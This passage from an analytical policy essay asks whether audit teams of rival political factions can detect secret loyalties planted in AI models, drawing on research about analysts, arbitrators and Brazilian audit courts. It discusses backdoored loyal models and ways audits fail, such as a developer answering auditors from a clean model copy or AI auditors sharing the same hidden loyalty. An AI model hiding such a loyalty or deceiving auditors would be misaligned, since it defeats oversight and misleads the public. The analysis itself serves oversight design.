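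Analysts whose party did not hold the presidency lowered ratings by 0.013 notches more per quarter than other analysts did. A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A–. Over a four-year term the difference adds up to 0.21 notches, equivalent to downgrading one extra company in five by a notch. Kempf and Tsoutsoura compare this with the effect Becker and Milbourn found from Fitch's growth, which they put at 0.19 notches.

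The 2016 election gives the clearest evidence that politics caused the difference. Democratic and Republican analysts had been changing ratings similarly, but in the month of Donald Trump's unexpected victory the Democrats lowered theirs by 0.034 notches more. The effect was larger among analysts who voted often and absent for companies that depend little on the wider economy. The analysts apparently disagreed in good faith about what the new president would do to the economy. Nobody had appointed them to represent a party, and their employers would presumably have preferred them to ignore politics.

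Analysts who opposed those in power gave less accurate ratings on both of the measures that Kempf and Tsoutsoura used, which suggests that they weren't simply looking harder. Over three years, agencies revised these analysts' ratings by 0.10 notches more than other analysts' ratings, about 11% of the average revision. Kempf and Tsoutsoura caution that their data cover few elections, and that a downgrade can itself damage the company. The analysts were also forecasting the economy rather than looking for a specific fault. Still, an auditor who distrusts a politician may be more likely both to find a loyalty to him and to imagine one.

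Share prices fell by about the same amount whichever group of analysts announced a downgrade. Kempf and Tsoutsoura suggest that investors may not have known the analysts' parties. On a rival-faction team, everyone would know each member's side, so readers could allow for the bias, although a reader who overcorrected might ignore a true warning.

### Politicians who appoint auditors in Brazil

Brazil's state audit courts come closest to the rival-faction proposal, because politicians choose people to audit other politicians. Each court has seven members, called councillors, who check the annual accounts of the state's municipalities. The state legislature names four. The governor chooses one almost freely and must pick the other two from shortlists of career auditors and public prosecutors. When a seat is empty, a career auditor whom no politician appointed fills in.

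The courts assign each municipality's accounts to a councillor by lottery. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira, 2016) uses this lottery as a natural experiment, with 22,542 cases from six states between 2000 and 2009. Professional staff prepare the evidence in every case, so each type of councillor should have been judging similar mayors on similar evidence. On average, the courts rejected a quarter of the accounts.

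| Comparison | Difference in the share of accounts rejected |
|---|---|
| Political appointees against all career officials | 2.3 points lower |
| Career officials the governor picked against those nobody picked | 3.4 points lower |
| Political appointees against career officials nobody picked | 4.6 points lower |
| Political appointees judging a mayor from the party that named them, against other political appointees | 4 points lower |
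| Political appointees judging a mayor from the party that named them, against career officials nobody picked | 9.3 points lower |

The last figure is more than a third of the average rejection rate. Hidalgo and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and comparisons with officials nobody picked rest on only three of the six states. They found no such leniency towards mayors from parties allied with the one that named the councillor.

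Brazilian councillors keep their posts until a compulsory retirement age, and the politicians who appoint them can't remove them. A lottery decides which accounts they judge, and the courts have their own budgets. The politicians therefore lack most of the powers that a company holds over its auditor, but the power to choose who judges the accounts was enough to make the results more lenient. This was true even when the law restricted the governor to a shortlist of professionals. Career auditors who later received a permanent seat had rejected 37% of accounts while filling in for councillors, compared with 45% for those who never got one, so governors seem to have known which candidates were more lenient.

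Career officials rejected accounts about as often as political appointees did on courts where the appointees came from a narrow range of parties. On more politically diverse courts, career officials' rejection rate was about 8 points higher. Hidalgo and colleagues think that career officials on a one-party court fear reprisals from its allied members, and can act more freely when those members are divided.

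This is the best evidence here for mixing rivals, but the more diverse courts may have differed in other ways, because the lottery assigned only cases to councillors, not diversity to courts. Hidalgo and colleagues also measured only the gap between career officials and political appointees on the same court, which could have widened because the officials became stricter or because the appointees became more lenient. If their explanation is right, the rivals helped mainly by leaving the non-partisan members alone, and a team made up entirely of factions' nominees could not benefit in that way.

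Opposition parties can rarely win a seat on these courts, because nominees need a majority in the legislature. The courts' diversity must therefore come mostly from changes in which party holds power. A team that guaranteed each faction a seat would be more balanced from the start than these courts.

### Weighing evidence and looking for it

In most of these settings, someone other than the judge had gathered the evidence, but finding the evidence is most of the job in a loyalty audit. The table compares each setting with such an audit.

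| Setting | Similar to a loyalty audit | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic experts | Ambiguous evidence; experts who know their side; mistakes that may never come to light | Everyone scored the same prepared files |
| Arbitrators | Opposing sides name members who decide together | Each side's lawyers search for evidence and attack the other's |
| Rating analysts | Technical judgments coloured by politics | Nobody chose the analysts for their politics; they forecast rather than search |
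| Audit courts | Politicians name the people who judge their allies and rivals | Staff collect the evidence, and the law says what counts as a violation |

The studies are therefore more relevant to what happens after a team finds something odd. If a model summarizes one politician's tax plan more favorably than a rival's, the team must decide whether the cause is a hidden loyalty, a bias in the training data or a real difference in the quality of the plans. The experts in Murrie and colleagues' study split according to the side they were assigned to, even though their questions were much more familiar.

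None of these researchers tested the main argument for putting partisans on the team, which is that they find more than neutral people do. The defence experts in Otzipka and Volbert's study paid more attention to evidence that helped their side. That would be a fault in a judge, but it could be useful in someone searching for evidence, if the other side has someone searching just as selectively and both have access to everything.

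### One report or several?

Putting rivals on the same panel doesn't guarantee that they will check one another. In Brazil the councillor who draws a case proposes a decision and the others vote on it. In Hidalgo and colleagues' data from four states, the court disagreed with the proposal in less than 1% of cases in Pernambuco and less than 9% in Rio de Janeiro. Challenging a colleague takes time, and councillors who do so can expect challenges to their own cases. Rating agencies also decide by committee, yet the covering analyst's political party still affected the rating. A mixed team that let one member write the report might end up publishing that member's opinion.

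Shared responsibility can also reduce effort. If a company hires two firms to audit it jointly, each may hope the other will do the hard work. A single auditor would run a test that costs $100,000 if it reduced the expected penalty for a missed fraud by $150,000. Two firms that shared the penalty equally would each save only $75,000, so neither would pay for the test alone. They could split the cost, but each would have to trust the other to do its half properly. Rival factions have less of this problem when the suspect is a leader of one faction, because the other won't rely on that faction to investigate. The problem could return when the suspect is a foreign government that both dislike.

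Requiring a team to agree also gives every member a veto. Suppose a two-person team, with one member from faction A and one from faction B, must decide whether a model secretly favours A's leader. If it does, B's member reports it 60% of the time and A's member 10%. If it doesn't, B's member wrongly reports that it does 20% of the time and A's member 1%. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that the two members don't influence each other.

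| Rule | Team reports a real loyalty | Team accuses a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Either member can publish a finding | 64% | 21% |
| Both members must agree | 6% | 0.2% |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false accusations, but it also suppresses nine in ten of the true findings that separate reports would have revealed. Fewer would be suppressed if B's member could persuade A's member with evidence, as may have happened on the many tribunals where nobody dissented. But a reluctant member can also bargain over the wording, and a phrase such as "some responses warrant further study" could describe anything from a trivial oddity to a planted loyalty.

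Separate reports make the disagreement visible, but someone else has to settle it. In court, a judge or jury does that. Members of the public who read two contradictory reports about a politician's AI would probably believe the one from their own side, so publishing both might change few minds.

Technical evidence can make this easier than it is in court. If B's member finds a set of questions that reliably makes the model favour A's leader, anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test. A false accusation should fail that check quickly, so the higher rate of false alarms under separate reports would do less harm. Nobody can check a clean finding this way, so readers have to judge it by how hard B's member looked for problems and whether that member was free to publish a dissent.

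## Does an audit team of rival factions remove the conflict or move it?

A team of rival factions can remove most of the conflict when a model secretly favours one faction's leader and the other faction's member is free to look for that loyalty and publish the findings. In most other cases the conflict moves to whoever appoints the members, pays them or decides what they see. Economists have studied when people with opposed interests reveal the truth between them, and the conditions they found are hard to meet.

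### Why opposed interests can bring out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can depend on people who have a stake in the decision. The parties in their model can hide facts but can't fake them. A decision maker who knows the parties' motives and the kind of facts they hold may not need them to compete, because she can treat silence as bad news. A used-car buyer, for example, can assume the worst about a seller who won't show the service record.

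Few people could read an AI auditor's silence that way, because they don't know which tests the auditor ran or what it hoped to find. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone doesn't generally protect a naive or badly informed decision maker. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because a fact that hurts one party helps another, who will reveal it. This is the best argument for a team of rival factions, because most readers of its reports would be voters and legislators with no expertise in AI.

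The parties in that model already hold the facts, whereas an audit team has to find them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be better to have each person search for evidence on only one side. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarizes the argument, a decision is easier to verify than the research behind it, so an employer has to reward researchers according to the decision.

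Suppose an official can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or change nothing. Searching for evidence in favour of either policy costs $10,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. The official adopts a policy only if there is evidence for it and none for the other. An investigator who searches for evidence for one policy therefore brings about a change 40% of the time. Searching for evidence for both raises that to only 48%, because two successful searches cancel out. A bonus for change would have to reach $125,000 for the extra eight percentage points to cover the cost of the second search.

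If the official instead hires one advocate for each policy and pays each a bonus only when their policy is chosen, an advocate who searches wins 24% of the time. A bonus of about $42,000 is then enough, and the official expects to pay $20,000 in total instead of $60,000.

A single auditor who finds that a model favours A's leader may have little reason to test whether it also favours B's leader, since finding both would suggest that the model is erratic, which is less of a scandal than a secret loyalty. Rival factions don't need a bonus for finding loyalties, because B gains politically whenever the public learns that a model secretly favours A. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, found that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each works for one side.

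If B's member finds strong evidence in the first week, A's member can at best make the result inconclusive. Beniers and colleagues show that an advocate in this position stops searching unless the employer also rewards an inconclusive result. They suggest that the advocates search in turn, so that the reward for the later search can depend on what the earlier one found. Searching in turn delays the decision or leaves less time for each search. An AI evaluator who gets four or five days with a model could hardly fit in two rounds.

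Partisans also withhold evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The further apart their opinions are, the harder the adviser searches for evidence and the more of it he withholds. B's member might therefore publish three conversations in which the model favoured A's leader and leave out forty in which it treated both leaders alike. If the team kept a shared log of every test, A's member could publish the other forty.

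These models suggest that a faction team works if four conditions hold. The loyalty must harm a faction that has a seat, and that faction's member must have enough access to find it. Other people must be able to check the evidence, and the member must be free to publish it. If each condition held in 80% of audits, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41%.

The condition about harm excludes more cases than it seems to. Banerjee and Aarne list foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups as the attackers who might tamper with a model. A model's loyalty to a foreign state would normally harm the developer and both factions, so most competent auditors would want to report it, whoever chose them. Having rival factions on the team helps most when an insider has tampered with the model for a domestic politician.

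The need to check evidence is just as restrictive. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on well-informed opponents when the burden of misreporting is prohibitive, but that this burden is often manageable. Anyone can edit a transcript of a conversation with a model, so a transcript proves little unless someone else can run the same test.

### What the team would report

The invented two-person team in the previous section could either miss a loyalty or hide it. To isolate the conflict of interest, suppose the auditors have already found something odd in a model and only have to decide whether to report it as a loyalty to A's leader. Of 10,000 such cases, 500 (5%) involve a real loyalty and the other 9,500 involve a harmless quirk.

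An auditor chosen by the developer reports 30% of the real loyalties and wrongly reports 2% of the quirks as loyalties. A's member reports 10% of the loyalties and 2% of the quirks. B's member reports 90% of the loyalties and 30% of the quirks. These rates are invented too, and the example assumes that the members judge independently.

| | Real loyalties reported | Quirks reported as loyalties | Chance that an alarm is right |
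|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's auditor | 150 (30%) | 190 (2%) | 44% |
| Either member may publish | 455 (91%) | 2,983 (31%) | 13% |
| Both members must agree | 45 (9%) | 57 (0.6%) | 44% |

If either member may publish, the team exposes three times as many real loyalties as the developer's auditor does, but about seven in eight of its alarms are false. Voters who had heard several false alarms might reasonably ignore the next one. If both members must agree, the team's alarms are exactly as likely to be true as those of the developer's auditor, but it raises far fewer, so it would be worse than the arrangement it replaced.

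B's member alone would report 90% of loyalties to A's leader, and adding A's member raises that to just 91%. Having both members is useful because nobody knows beforehand whose leader the model favours. A lone auditor from B would report perhaps only 10% of loyalties to B's own leader.

Now suppose an alarm counts only if an outsider repeats the test and gets the same result. The outsider reproduces 95% of the findings that come from real loyalties and 5% of those that come from quirks. If either member may publish, 432 real loyalties and 149 quirks pass the check, so 74% of confirmed alarms are correct. The team then reports nearly three times as many real loyalties as the developer's auditor did without a check, and makes fewer false accusations.

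The same check would make the developer's auditor right 94% of the time, but it would still have exposed only 143 of 500 loyalties. Checking evidence removes false alarms but can't recover a finding that an auditor never reported. It therefore helps most with an auditor who reports too much, as a political opponent is likely to. The check would presumably also lead B's member to repeat a test privately before risking a public failure.

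The gain shrinks if a loyalty appears only occasionally. If the outsider could reproduce only 40% of the real findings, 182 would pass and an alarm would be right 55% of the time. The checking also costs money, because the outsider would have to repeat 3,438 tests for the faction team, compared with 340 for the developer's auditor. The outsider would also need access to the same model. A developer that chose the outsider could use a careless re-test to dismiss a true finding.

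### When the developer is the suspect

The example depends on B's member wanting to expose the loyalty. Suppose instead that the model is loyal to the developer's chief executive, who has friends in both parties. Both factions use the developer's models in their campaigns, and the developer pays both members' fees. If each member behaves like the developer's own auditor, reporting 30% of real loyalties and 2% of quirks, a team in which either member may publish would report 51% of loyalties and 4% of quirks.

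Two auditors with no politics would do equally well, because the improvement comes from having two chances instead of one. Even that improvement is probably overestimated, since both members have the same reason to keep quiet. If whatever silences A's member also silences B's, the team will report 30% of the loyalties, the same as one auditor.

If someone who doesn't depend on the developer and reports 80% of real loyalties replaced one of the two, the total would rise to 86%, even with the other member still timid. So when the developer is the suspect, a member's financial independence matters much more than their party. But if the chief executive openly supports A, B has its usual motive to expose him, and the result would be closer to the earlier example.

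A competing developer would have the skill and a motive to look for problems. Forethought similarly suggests that, in high-stakes settings, projects with comparable technology could have their AI systems monitor one another. But a competitor would also like to see the audited developer's trade secrets, and it has a commercial reason to exaggerate what it finds. It would probably want audits to stay mild, because it would be audited too. A competitor's AI agents might be more useful than its staff. Forethought warns that a project's audit of its own models could be unreliable because the AI systems doing the audit might have the same secret loyalty. METR gave much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents, and a team of rival factions with too many logs to read would do the same. It should at least use agents from a developer other than the one being audited.

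### The faction as paymaster

An auditor paid by a developer worries about the next contract. A faction's nominee has less reason to worry about that, but probably hopes for a job, a candidacy or an appointment from the party. The obvious remedy is to pay every member of the audit team the same fee from an outside fund, which could be financed by a compulsory levy on developers. Kim's result suggests that the fund might not need to pay partisans much.

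Paying members from an outside fund ends the faction's control over their fees but not over their careers. Suppose the fund pays each member $300,000 a year, and after the audit the party can offer a job worth $100,000 a year more than the member could earn elsewhere. Over ten years, at the 10% discount rate used earlier, that offer is worth about $610,000, or roughly two years of the fund's salary. A two-year ban on taking jobs from the party would only reduce that to about $510,000. A much longer ban would put off most people with political ambitions, who may also have the strongest motive to search.

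Fixed terms would stop a party from recalling a member who embarrassed it, and the developer from dropping one who embarrassed the company. But they wouldn't prevent the appointment of someone sympathetic. The politicians who appoint Brazil's audit councillors can't remove them, yet the councillors were lenient to mayors from the party that had appointed them.

Random re-checks could detect this problem if a regulator planted loyalties in test models, as it might to score the evaluators in a lottery. The regulator would occasionally give A's member a model trained to favour A's leader, without telling him. A member who found 12 of 20 planted loyalties to other people but only two of 20 to his own leader could hardly blame a lack of skill. Since he couldn't tell a planted loyalty from a real one, hiding either would be risky.

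A regulator would need years to collect such a record, because few developers build advanced models. If it planted the loyalties in small open models, members might recognise that these weren't the real product and report on them more honestly. If it planted them in a developer's own model, the developer would have to help and might warn someone.

### Choosing the factions

Someone has to decide which groups get a seat on the team. If the law gives one to each party in the legislature, the team will check for loyalties to those parties' leaders, but its members may have little reason to look for loyalty to a wealthy donor who funds them all. The members also have no motive to expose a model that helps every seated faction, for example by favouring sitting legislators over newcomers.

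Adding seats covers more suspects but produces more false alarms. If any member could publish alone, a team with A's member and four members from hostile factions, each with B's tendency to overreport, would accuse a harmless model 76% of the time, which would make the team nearly useless without a re-test. The outsider's check would reduce that rate to about 4%, provided that the fund could pay for so many re-tests.

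The power to approve individual members matters as much as the number of seats. OpenAI already approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security. Suppose B offers three candidates, who would report 90%, 60% and 30% of loyalties to A's leader, and the developer approves only the third. The team would then report 37% of those loyalties, compared with 91% if the developer had approved only the first, and would still look balanced to the public. A government controlled by A could block candidates in the same way by denying them security clearances.

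The developer should therefore have to take its security objections to an outside body, and B should be able to name a replacement who is just as unwelcome. Drawing the member by lot from a list would also remove the final choice, which Brazilian governors used to pick the more lenient professionals from their shortlists. But a party that writes its own list can fill it with obedient people. If a neutral body writes the list, the members will have less reason to protect a party, but also less reason to search hard against its rivals. Partisanship produces both the effort and the bias, so no selection method is likely to remove all the bias and keep all the effort.

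### The right to publish

Separate reports avoid both vetoes and deadlock, so each member should have a right to publish that doesn't depend on the developer, the rest of the team or the member's own faction. Some members may still not use that right.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that the effect of having several people disclose evidence depends on whether revealing it costs more than hiding it. In its model, several people may each hold a piece of genuine evidence, and each wants to push the decision maker's belief up or down. They can stay silent but can't lie, and silence is ambiguous because some of them have no evidence. If revealing and hiding are both free, each person reveals as much as they would alone.

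That changes when publishing takes effort. Suppose B's member wants the public to believe that the model is loyal to A's leader. The public would put the probability at 40% if he published his evidence and at 30% if he didn't. Publishing means weeks of argument over redactions, which he will accept for a gain of at least ten percentage points, so on his own he would publish. Now add another member who may also have evidence. B's member expects that evidence to move the public towards what he believes is the truth, say to 35%, even if he does nothing. Publishing would then gain him only five points, so he stays quiet.

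A penalty for hiding evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose A's member has the same evidence and wants the public to doubt the loyalty. He will risk the penalty to keep the estimate at 30% instead of 40%, but not for a smaller gain. If someone else's evidence would probably raise the estimate to 35% anyway, hiding his own would gain him only five points, so he publishes it.

Kartik and colleagues find that these effects don't depend on whether the members' interests are opposed. Adding even a hostile member can leave the public worse informed overall when revealing evidence is more burdensome than hiding it, but an extra member always helps when hiding it is more burdensome. A penalty for hiding evidence therefore has to outweigh the burden of publishing it. Reducing that burden without adding a penalty isn't a safe substitute, because in some of their cases it leaves the decision maker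 worse off.

Current agreements with AI evaluators wrongly favor silence over publication. An evaluator who publishes has to negotiate over redactions and may strain its relationship with the developer, while one who keeps quiet risks very little. Kartik and colleagues describe a case in which silence was punished. In 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A comparable penalty for audit members would need a clear duty to report and a way to detect breaches. The common log and the planted loyalties would help with detection.

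The model applies only roughly to a faction team. It assumes that each person has separate evidence, while team members working from a common log would share much of theirs. It also assumes that nobody can lie, which is realistic only if an outsider can repeat the tests. But it shows that adding an opponent to the team isn't enough to make the other members more candid.

### Control over access

A developer keeps much of its influence over a team of rival factions as long as it decides what the team sees. OpenAI limited both the scope and the time of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the three researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public. If two of the three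 had come from opposing parties, they would have faced the same limits, and the inquiry still wouldn't have covered a secret loyalty that fell outside the seven questions.

Equal access among members is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because all of them may have equally little. A developer could also deceive them all in the same way, for example by sending the team's questions to a clean copy of the model and returning its answers. Each member would honestly report finding nothing, and the agreement between political rivals would make the false result more convincing.

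Goyal and colleagues tested a simple version of this trick. They trained 1,500 small models to sort data into two classes, then tried to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal workings was decisive. In a separate test on four large language models, partial access to the internal workings was also crucial for detecting lies, while more queries and computing power helped only modestly.

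Queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for measuring the average difference in how a small model treated two groups. A faction team could use such a test to check whether a model describes one party's policies more favorably across thousands of questions, and a developer might then reasonably offer more computing power instead of internal access. The failure of query-only audits suggests that this would be a poor substitute for a team looking for a narrow loyalty that a developer had deliberately hidden. All these results come from controlled experiments, and none of the models had a secret loyalty.

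Members also need equal computing budgets. If B's member could run 100,000 test conversations and A's only 5,000, the team would examine A's leader more thoroughly than B's, even though both members had the same legal access. The outside fund should therefore pay for the tests as well as the salaries, and forbid the parties from adding their own money.

If auditors had a legal right to inspect the model, its training data and its internal workings, the developer would no longer control access. Forethought recommends giving auditors the same AI research tools as the developer, so that nobody can create a loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect. But if the developer refused to open its files, the team would have to ask a regulator or a court to enforce its right of access, and the regulator might answer to a president from party A. B's member would then need A's officials to help it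 search for a loyalty to A's leader. Letting each member sue without the regulator's approval would reduce this dependence, but the developer could stall and release its next model before the judge ruled.
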